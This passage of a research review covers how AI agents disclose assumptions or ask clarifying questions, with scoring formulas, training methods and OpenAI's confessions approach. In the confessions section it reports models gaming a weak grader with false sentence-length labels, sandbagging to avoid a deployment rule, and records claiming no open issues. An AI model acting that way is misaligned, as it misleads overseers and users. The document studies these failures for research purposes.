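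Zhao and colleagues' experiments show why the controls matter. Their agents had to cancel a flight booking under a given name, and the search returned only the first match. Three of the newest Claude and GPT models cancelled in 93 to 100% of runs when nothing hinted at a second booking, but in fewer than 15% when a note said that other bookings might also match. They were just as reluctant when only one booking existed, so the drop alone doesn't show sound caution.

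The same study proves that, in any paired test, an agent cannot behave differently in the two versions before it asks if nothing it can read differs between them. An agent that cannot open the delivery times cannot know whether its outlier rule matters, so a fair test has to give it access to the data.

### Listing the choices that matter

To score disclosures, evaluators also need a list of the consequential choices in each task. They can build one by varying the unstated parameters and rerunning the task.

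In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) examined findings from 20 published cancer studies. AI agents reproduced 579 of the findings in full. Six AI analysts then looked for defensible alternatives to the original choices, usually changing one choice at a time. At least one analyst flagged a major change for 55 findings, but 41 of these were each flagged by only one analyst. The analyst that flagged the most found only 26 of the 55.

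A co-author with medical expertise then examined ten flagged cases. In nine, the alternative was less defensible than the original or changed the conclusion only slightly, and the tenth needed further review. One AI analyst had reversed a finding about bone cancer survival by using a broader definition that added 3,974 records, but the expert thought the extra records probably changed which disease the study was about. An answer key from a single AI analyst could therefore miss many important choices and penalise agents for not mentioning alternatives that an expert would reject.

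When evaluators change one choice at a time, the choices that seem to matter can also depend on the starting point. With the interquartile rule for outliers, the mean and median delivery times are both 4.0 days, so the choice between them seems not to matter. With the limit of 3 standard deviations, the mean is 8.0 days and the median is 4.5. Evaluators should therefore test at least some choices in combination.

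They also need to know what the agent actually chose, which its report may not show. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) had language models extract the decisions from both the code and the written report of each analysis. They used 204 analyses that Bertran and colleagues had collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19 by human teams, all testing whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin.

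The AI reports alone revealed about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human reports about 53%. When Balaji and colleagues matched the code to the reports, only 7 to 9% of decisions had no corresponding statement. The difference may arise because a brief mention is enough to match a known line of code but not enough to tell a reader what the analyst did. The share of unmatched decisions also roughly doubled when the researchers used Sonnet instead of Opus for the matching, so a disclosure rate depends partly on the model used to measure it.

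### Scoring coverage and relevance

Two scores capture whether a report discloses the right things:

coverage = consequential choices disclosed ÷ all consequential choices

relevance = consequential choices disclosed ÷ all assumptions listed

Suppose an agent reports a company's average delivery time and makes five consequential choices: how to treat outliers, which type of average to use, whether to count weekends, whether to include cancelled orders, and whether to start the clock at order or dispatch. Its report lists ten assumptions, including the outlier rule and the treatment of weekends. The other eight concern matters such as rounding and file format, which change nothing important. The agent discloses two of the five consequential choices, so coverage is 0.4. Two of the ten listed assumptions are consequential, so relevance is 0.2.

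These scores adapt Ask-F1, a measure for clarifying questions from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026). Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of gaps that an agent's questions resolve and the share of its questions that are relevant, so it is low whenever either share is low. The table applies the same formula, 2 × coverage × relevance ÷ (coverage + relevance), to the report above and three alternatives.

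| Assumptions listed | Consequential ones among them | Coverage | Relevance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

The formula penalises an agent that lists everything, but it also ranks a report with one useful disclosure above a report with two. Evaluators should therefore publish coverage and relevance separately. Tasks with no consequential choices need their own measure, such as the number of unnecessary notes, because calculating coverage for them would require dividing by zero.

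Some omissions are also worse than others. If the choice about cancelled orders matters six times as much as each of the other four, the report with ten assumptions has a weighted coverage of 2 ÷ 10, or 0.2. *A Reliability Test for Ambiguous Instructions* recommends that people who know the work set such weights before the test, so that the results can't influence the weights.

A test should also check that each disclosure is true. In Balaji and colleagues' study, when reports mentioned a decision, they matched the code about 92% of the time for AI and 85% for people. A report that describes the interquartile rule when the code removed only the 36-day order should get no credit for disclosing its outlier rule.

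### Testing vague words

Most tests of underspecified tasks remove information. UNDERSPEC-DR also replaces technical terms with general ones such as "a fungus", which has few borderline cases and so is not vague in the way that "large" is. Results from such tests may not apply to vague words, which agents in *LHAW* sometimes found harder to notice than information that was missing entirely.

Trinh and colleagues include some vague wording in their tasks. In one database task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" without being given a definition of "quick", and in a programming task, the software must handle part of a version number "appropriately". But they gave every gap a single correct resolution and kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking for clarification. An agent that counted stops under 25 seconds and told the user it had done so would fail unless that happened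 to be the hidden threshold.

A disclosure test for vague words could accept any sensible threshold. Its designers might proceed as follows:

1. Start with an exact request, such as "List the customers who have waited more than 30 days for a refund."
2. Replace the value with a phrase that a real user might write, such as "a long time".
3. Ask people who do this kind of work what value they would use, which gives a range of plausible thresholds.
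4. Run the task across that range. If the list of customers changes, the choice is consequential, and if it stays the same, the task can be a control.
5. In some versions, put the company's own definition in a file that the agent can open. The agent should then find it and use it.

An agent would pass the consequential cases if it used a threshold within the range, or the company's definition where there was one, and stated it correctly. It would also need a final message where it could state the threshold. The survey in step 3 is the expensive part, but without it the designers would be relying on their own idea of "a long time" instead of other people's.

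### Whether anyone reads the list

One objection to disclosing assumptions is that users don't read long lists of them, and a note they only skim may take more time than it saves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested such lists with 12 employees of a large technology company. Each participant judged whether an agent's answers were correct, using an ordinary log of its steps for some tasks and a new display for others. The new display added a checklist of requirements and a list of assumptions, with links to the evidence.

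Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the log and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. They rejected wrong answers faster with the new display, taking an average of 230 seconds compared with 271 with the log. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6.

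The study can't show how much of this the assumptions caused, because the display also marked completed requirements with green ticks, which may have reassured people. The researchers also wrote the lists by hand, and an agent's own lists might be less clear. Still, the comments support the objection. One participant thought there were "too many requirements" and expected to check only some of them. In an earlier round, another participant asked for the assumptions in order of importance. But two participants worried that a display with few or no assumptions had left something out.

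An agent can address both concerns by stating the choices that most affect the result next to it and logging the rest separately. The first list can often be short. Balaji and colleagues found 317 points at which the referee analyses could diverge, but only 17 were both common and seriously contested. A rare choice can still matter, so the agent should select choices by their effect on the result rather than by how often analysts disagree.

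Researchers could measure the effect of length directly. They could give users the same report with either three or thirty listed assumptions, one of which is wrong for the user's purpose, and count how many ask for a correction.

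## Training models to ask and to disclose

Models that can recognise an ambiguous question still rarely ask about it, and general improvements may not change that. Liu and colleagues found that an agent's skill at holding back is largely independent of its skill at completing tasks. Developers may therefore have to train models specifically to ask questions and disclose their assumptions. It is hard to design a reward that favours useful questions and disclosures over needless ones.

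### Why raters prefer an answer to a question

Developers often train chat models on human preferences. Raters rank several possible next replies in a conversation, and the model learns to write replies like the ones they preferred. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) suggests that this procedure discourages clarifying questions. Raters who see only the next reply can't tell what a question would lead to, so a complete answer looks better even if it rests on a guess.

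Suppose ten people ask how long a football match lasts. Six mean soccer and four mean American football. One reply gives the length of a soccer match, and another asks which sport the user means. The six who mean soccer will probably prefer the first reply, because it is correct and immediate. If the model is trained on the majority's preference, it learns to guess instead of asking.

### Judging a reply by where it leads

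An earlier approach limited how many questions a system could ask instead of training it to ask them. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, split the problem into deciding when to ask, choosing the question and using the reply. They let a system ask about a fixed share of its inputs, such as 10%, and measured whether it chose those where clarification would help most. Their method simulated several conversations per input to estimate how much users' intentions might vary. At the 10% limit, it improved performance twice as much as choosing inputs at random.

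In the 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues trained models by letting the conversation continue for one more exchange before judging it. In the football example, each of the ten users would answer the model's question and then get an answer about their own sport. If the model knows both answers, asking scores higher because it satisfies all ten users, while guessing satisfies six.

Training favors the direct answer when asking would satisfy the same number of users. If all ten users meant soccer, both replies would satisfy everyone, and the model would learn not to ask. It would also learn not to ask if it knew nothing about American football, because asking would still satisfy only six users.

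To simulate the users, the researchers used datasets in which annotators had given different answers to the same question. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well the trained models' answers matched what the users wanted.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, no preference training | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
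| Always asks, trained on single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on the continued conversation | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on the continued conversation | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows show that preferences between single replies are a poor guide to which question is best. They don't test whether raters prefer answers over clarifying questions, so that part of the explanation remains a conjecture.

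In the last row, models that could choose whether to ask did so in roughly 60% of cases and lost most of the benefit. Llama 2's choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices at the same rate.

The tie rule also gives almost no weight to the burden of answering a question. If nine of the ten users meant soccer, guessing would satisfy nine and asking would satisfy ten, so asking would win even though nine people had to answer an unnecessary question. Subtracting a penalty for each question would fix this. With a penalty of 0.15, asking would score 0.85 and guessing 0.9. In the original example, asking would still win by 0.85 to 0.6.

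### CIGAsk

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used separate rewards for deciding to ask and for asking something useful. Their method, CIGAsk, is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training strengthens the attempts that earn the most reward. It works as follows:

1. The model gets a question such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", along with a table that gives figures for 2018 and 2019.
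2. It makes five attempts. In each one, it can ask up to three clarifying questions before it answers.
3. GPT-4o plays the user. It knows which year the user meant and has instructions to reveal only what the model asks about.
4. Each attempt earns a reward for the final answer, a reward for the usefulness of each question, and a bonus or penalty for the decision to ask.
5. Training strengthens the attempts that did better than the others in the group.

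The usefulness reward depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

gain = ln P(correct answer, with the reply) − ln P(correct answer, without the reply).

A reference model that stays fixed during training supplies both probabilities. Suppose it gives the correct figure a 40% probability without the user's reply. If the model being trained asks which year the user means and the reply raises the probability to 80%, the gain is ln 2, or about 0.69. CIGAsk multiplies this by 0.3, for a reward of about 0.21. If the model being trained asks for "more context" and the user only repeats the question, the probability stays at 40% and the reward is zero.

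The bonus depends on a label in the training data that marks each query as ambiguous or clear.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

Training compares attempts at the same query, so only the differences within each row matter. The bonus favours asking by 0.6 on an ambiguous query and answering by 0.3 on a clear one, so it leans towards asking.

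On PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 79.5 out of 100 for its answers. The same model scored 31.2 when it always answered directly and 17.7 when it always asked first. When a prompt let it choose between the two, it scored 48.1 and asked about clear queries more often than ambiguous ones. Li and colleagues conclude that prompting isn't enough. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), however, found that some prompts made models more efficient and others made them better at working out what the user meant.

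Li and colleagues also trained versions without one or both of the extra rewards.

| Extra rewards | Answer score | Asked about ambiguous queries | Asked about clear queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and bonus | 79.5 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Usefulness only | 73.6 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Bonus only | 74.4 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 68.3 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus accounts for most of the change in when the model asks. It adds about 6 points to the answer score, and the usefulness reward adds about 5, whether or not the other is present. Without the bonus, the model's questions failed about twice as often, for example because the model answered its own question before the user could. Each row comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences.

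Only 16% of PACIFIC's queries are ambiguous, so a model that asks needless questions on 26% of the clear ones would ask more needless questions than useful ones. In 100 typical queries, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The same training on another model, Gemma 2 9B, gave a much better balance, with about 13 useful questions and 3 needless ones. The reward alone therefore doesn't determine how selective a model becomes.

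The fixed reference model was essential. When the model in training scored the usefulness of its own questions, the answer score fell to 60.7, lower than with no usefulness reward at all. The quality of the simulated user also mattered. The score was 67.7 with a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, which gave the right information in only one of eight cases checked. For example, when asked which expense it meant, it named research and development instead of administrative costs.

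It is less clear how well the habit carries over to other kinds of question. On NQ Open, a set of real search queries not used in training, the model asked for clarification on 9.4% of the queries. Li and colleagues consider this suitably cautious. But Zhang and colleagues report that annotators for a related dataset judged about 56% of NQ Open's queries ambiguous, so the model may have asked too rarely.

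### Rewarding questions by their content

CLARITI, the model trained to question people who report software bugs, learned from a reward that looks only at the questions. The obvious alternative was to reward it when a coding agent later fixed the bug. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rejected this because each trial would take the agent up to 30 steps, and a failure wouldn't show which question was at fault. They scored each set of questions on four properties instead:

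- **New:** the shortened report doesn't already contain the answers.
- **Specific:** the questions differ from one another and from those about other bugs.
- **Answerable:** the full report contains the answers.
- **Important:** the questions concern information that helps agents succeed. A question about an error message has a weight of 0.34, and one about an external reference 0.065.

The reward is the average of the four scores, but a set that fails an early check gets no credit for the later ones. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly on answerability by asking for facts the user had already given, such as the exit code of a failed build.

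The coding agent solved 36.8% of 250 problems when the reward included all four properties. It solved 32.0% without the importance score and 24.4% without the answerability score, hardly more than the 22.4% it solved without asking questions. Answerability seems to matter most, at least when the user is a language model that can only repeat information from the full report.

In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) created AskBench's checklists by removing details from complete questions and listing what was missing. In one example, a question about a patient's chest pain lost the patient's age, medical history and heart-test results. During the conversation, a model earns 1 point for a question that covers every missing detail and 0.8 for one that covers some. It loses 0.8 for a question that covers none and 2 for answering too early. At the end, it gains 1 for a correct answer,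 and loses 1 for a wrong answer or 2 for asking another question instead of answering.

These numbers may lead the model to ask extra questions. If training adds up the points from each turn, two partial questions earn 1.6, more than a single question that covers everything. Taken literally, the formula also penalises answering before the last turn, even when the model has all the details it needs.

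Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on incomplete questions from 33.2% to 61.5%. After training, the model obtained every missing detail before 67.9% of its answers, up from 21.4%. Better questions may not explain the whole gain, because the model's accuracy on complete medical questions also rose, from 65.3% to 93.6%. On a separate test, it carried out 62.5% of clear tasks without asking a question, down from 100%, though the reported percentages suggest that this test had only eight clear tasks.

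*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained models to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. When training did not penalize declining answerable questions, the model became best at handling unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply.

The four methods for training questions need different information about each task.

| Method | What the training data must contain | What earns the reward |
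|---|---|---|
| Continued conversations | The answers that different users want | Satisfying more users |
| CIGAsk | The correct answer and an ambiguity label | A correct answer, useful replies and asking at the right time |
| CLARITI | The full bug report and importance weights | New, specific, answerable and important questions |
| AskBench | The correct answer and a list of missing details | Covering the list and answering correctly |

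All of them assume that the user has a particular answer or detail in mind, so they don't suit a user who wants to delegate the choice.

They also give no credit for stating a choice. CIGAsk tells the model to give only the value as its final answer. On an ambiguous query, an answer labelled "for 2019" would get the same 0.3 penalty for not asking as an unlabelled guess. A model trained this way could become better at asking but worse at disclosing its assumptions.

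### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for training disclosure separately from the answer. After the model has replied to the user, a system message asks it for a report on that reply. The report, called a confession, contains:

- the explicit and implicit instructions, constraints and goals that the answer should have met;
- an assessment of whether the answer met each one;
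- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

A separate grader scores the confession for completeness, accuracy and coverage of the uncertainties. That score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated on a test keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as cheating or breaking instructions. On average, the model failed to comply and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, not just those where it misbehaved. The share of misbehaviour that it hid or missed would be 22% if it misbehaved in 20% of cases, and 8.8% if it misbehaved in 50%.

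In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answer and the confession. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training continued, the grader caught fewer of these failures, but the model came to admit nearly all of them in its confessions.

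Barak, Wu and colleagues explain this in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026) by comparing the chances of success. If an honest program has a 10% chance of passing its tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training favours the trick. In the confession, a lie might also fool the grader half the time, but a true admission is easy to support with evidence. If the grader accepts the admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward.

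The follow-up also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was more likely to identify the specific instruction it had broken, though results varied between tests. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, its confessions appeared to get worse. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to avoid a rule against deploying models that scored too well.

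These gains may come from greater thoroughness rather than greater honesty, because a model that learns to write longer and more careful reports will also mention more of its faults. That thoroughness would still be valuable to a user who wants to know about hidden choices.

OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept. In January 2026, Barak and colleagues were still planning to test it at a larger scale. Because the grader needs no record of whether the model complied, they hope to add confessions to all the tasks used in ordinary training.

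### A confession about a vague threshold

Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the large files". It deletes 40 files over 1 GB and replies only that the job is done. A good confession might be:

> The user asked me to delete the large files but did not define "large". I deleted all files over 1 GB, a threshold I chose without looking for a storage policy. I'm not sure I kept every file I should have, because 28 of the deleted files were between 1 and 5 GB and the user may not consider those large. I told the user about the deletion but did not give the threshold.

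This should score well on all three criteria. A confession that claimed full compliance and listed no uncertainties should score badly on the last one, provided the grader notices that "large" is vague. Either way, the reward for the original reply stays the same. If raters like short replies, "Done" will keep earning a high score, and the user will learn about the threshold only if someone shows them the confession, by which time the files are gone.

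OpenAI's 4.4% figure reveals little about such cases. If deleting files over 1 GB is a reasonable way to follow the instruction, the agent complied, and a confession that left out the threshold would count as a correct report of good behaviour. The January comparison also focused on admissions of specific bad behaviour, so neither result shows how often the model lists a reasonable choice that the user might want to change.

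### Choices that a confession misses

A model can't report a choice it never notices. Asking for a confession may help by making the model look again for implicit instructions and ambiguities. But an agent that always takes "trading volume" to mean the number of shares may do so again when it writes its confession. OpenAI found that almost all of the failures that confessions missed came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore weakest when users most need to know about a hidden choice.

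More reinforcement learning may not teach a model to notice an ambiguous term, because it can only strengthen behaviour that appears in at least some attempts. If every attempt overlooks the second meaning of "volume", none earns a reward for mentioning it. Developers could start with written examples that point out the choice between meanings, or give the model two analyses that used different measures and ask why the results differ.

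The grader also has trouble assessing the effect of a model's choices. It can easily check an admission that a sentence has 11 words instead of 12, but to judge whether a 1 GB threshold mattered, it needs the result that a 5 GB threshold would have produced. For a research report, getting that result might take several complete reruns.

A claim that there is nothing to report is even harder to check. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave GPT-5.6-Sol 100 records of an agent's work. In each, a database query needed to answer the user's question had never returned its results. Without training the model for the task, Rocchia asked it to answer the question and add a structured record of any open issues. In two runs, the model stated in 70 and 71 of these structured records that nothing was open.

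A program could have caught this error by checking the agent's log for queries without results. A similar check wouldn't catch a vague word, because the log would show that the agent used 1 GB, but not that it had considered or should have considered another value.

### When listing everything pays

If the grader rewards coverage of uncertainties without penalising irrelevant ones, the easiest way to score well is to list everything. A penalty for irrelevant items would change this.

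Suppose an important choice earns W points when the model lists it, and an unimportant one costs p. If the model thinks a choice has a probability π of being important, listing it pays when

πW > (1 − π)p, or π > p ÷ (W + p).

With W = 1 and no penalty, the model should list any choice that has some chance of mattering. With p = 0.25, it should list only choices with more than a 20% chance of mattering, and with p = 1, only those with more than a 50% chance. Before an irreversible deletion, W might be 10. The cutoff with p = 1 would then fall to about 9%, so the model would mention even an unlikely problem.

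Like the coverage and relevance scores for testing disclosure, this rule needs a reliable list of the choices that matter. If the list leaves out a choice that matters, the penalty teaches the model not to disclose it.

### From the confession to the answer

No one has yet tested whether training a model to write confessions makes it more open in its main answer. There is reason to expect some effect, since the same model writes both. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that training on realistic scenarios that target beneficial traits also improved behaviour in areas outside the training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier work at Anthropic in which training models to be more honest in ordinary chat also improved their self-reports, a transfer in the opposite direction.

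But a model could also learn to put its doubts in the confession and leave them out of the answer, because the two are rewarded separately and the answer earns nothing extra for candour. *Split Personality Training* separates them further by putting the honest reporter in an add-on that stays inactive while the main model writes its answer. This protects the model's normal performance, but it also means training the reporter can't make the answer more open.

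Rocchia's experiment compared the main answers under different prompts. A language model judged whether each one mentioned the missing query results.

| Added to the prompt | Answers that mentioned the problem | Answers that left it out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 73 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 91 | 9 |
| A request for a record of open issues | 30 | 70 |

Asking for a record barely changed the answers, and the record mentioned the problem only in the 30 cases where the answer already did. An instruction about the answer itself had a much larger effect, but most of those answers still used the incomplete data after adding a caveat.

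This is weak evidence about trained confessions, because Rocchia tested only one model in one scenario. That model wrote its record together with its answer, whereas OpenAI's model is trained to confess and does so after answering. The experiment does show that giving a model a place to report problems isn't enough to make it report them.

A direct test would compare a model trained with confessions to one that had the same training without them. OpenAI already has such a pair. Researchers could give both models matched tasks like the delivery-time ones and score only the main answers, before requesting any confession. If confession training carries over to main answers, the model trained with confessions should state its choice more often than the other when the choice matters, and no more often when it doesn't.

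Developers could also extend Zhang and colleagues' method to reward models for disclosing their choices in the answer. Suppose ten simulated users ask for a list of the large files on a drive. Six mean files over 1 GB and four mean files over 5 GB. Listing the files over 1 GB without a note satisfies six users and scores 0.6. If the model adds a note stating the threshold, and the other four users read it and ask for a correction 80% of the time, the average score is 0.92. Asking users which threshold they mean would satisfy all ten but score 0.85, after a deduction of 0.15 for the interruption. The model would therefore learn to answer and state the threshold it chose.

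If the users ask the agent to delete the files instead, a note comes too late and the score stays at 0.6, so the model would learn to ask. For this to work, the simulated users must overlook notes as often as real people do. If they read every word, the model will learn to write long lists of assumptions.
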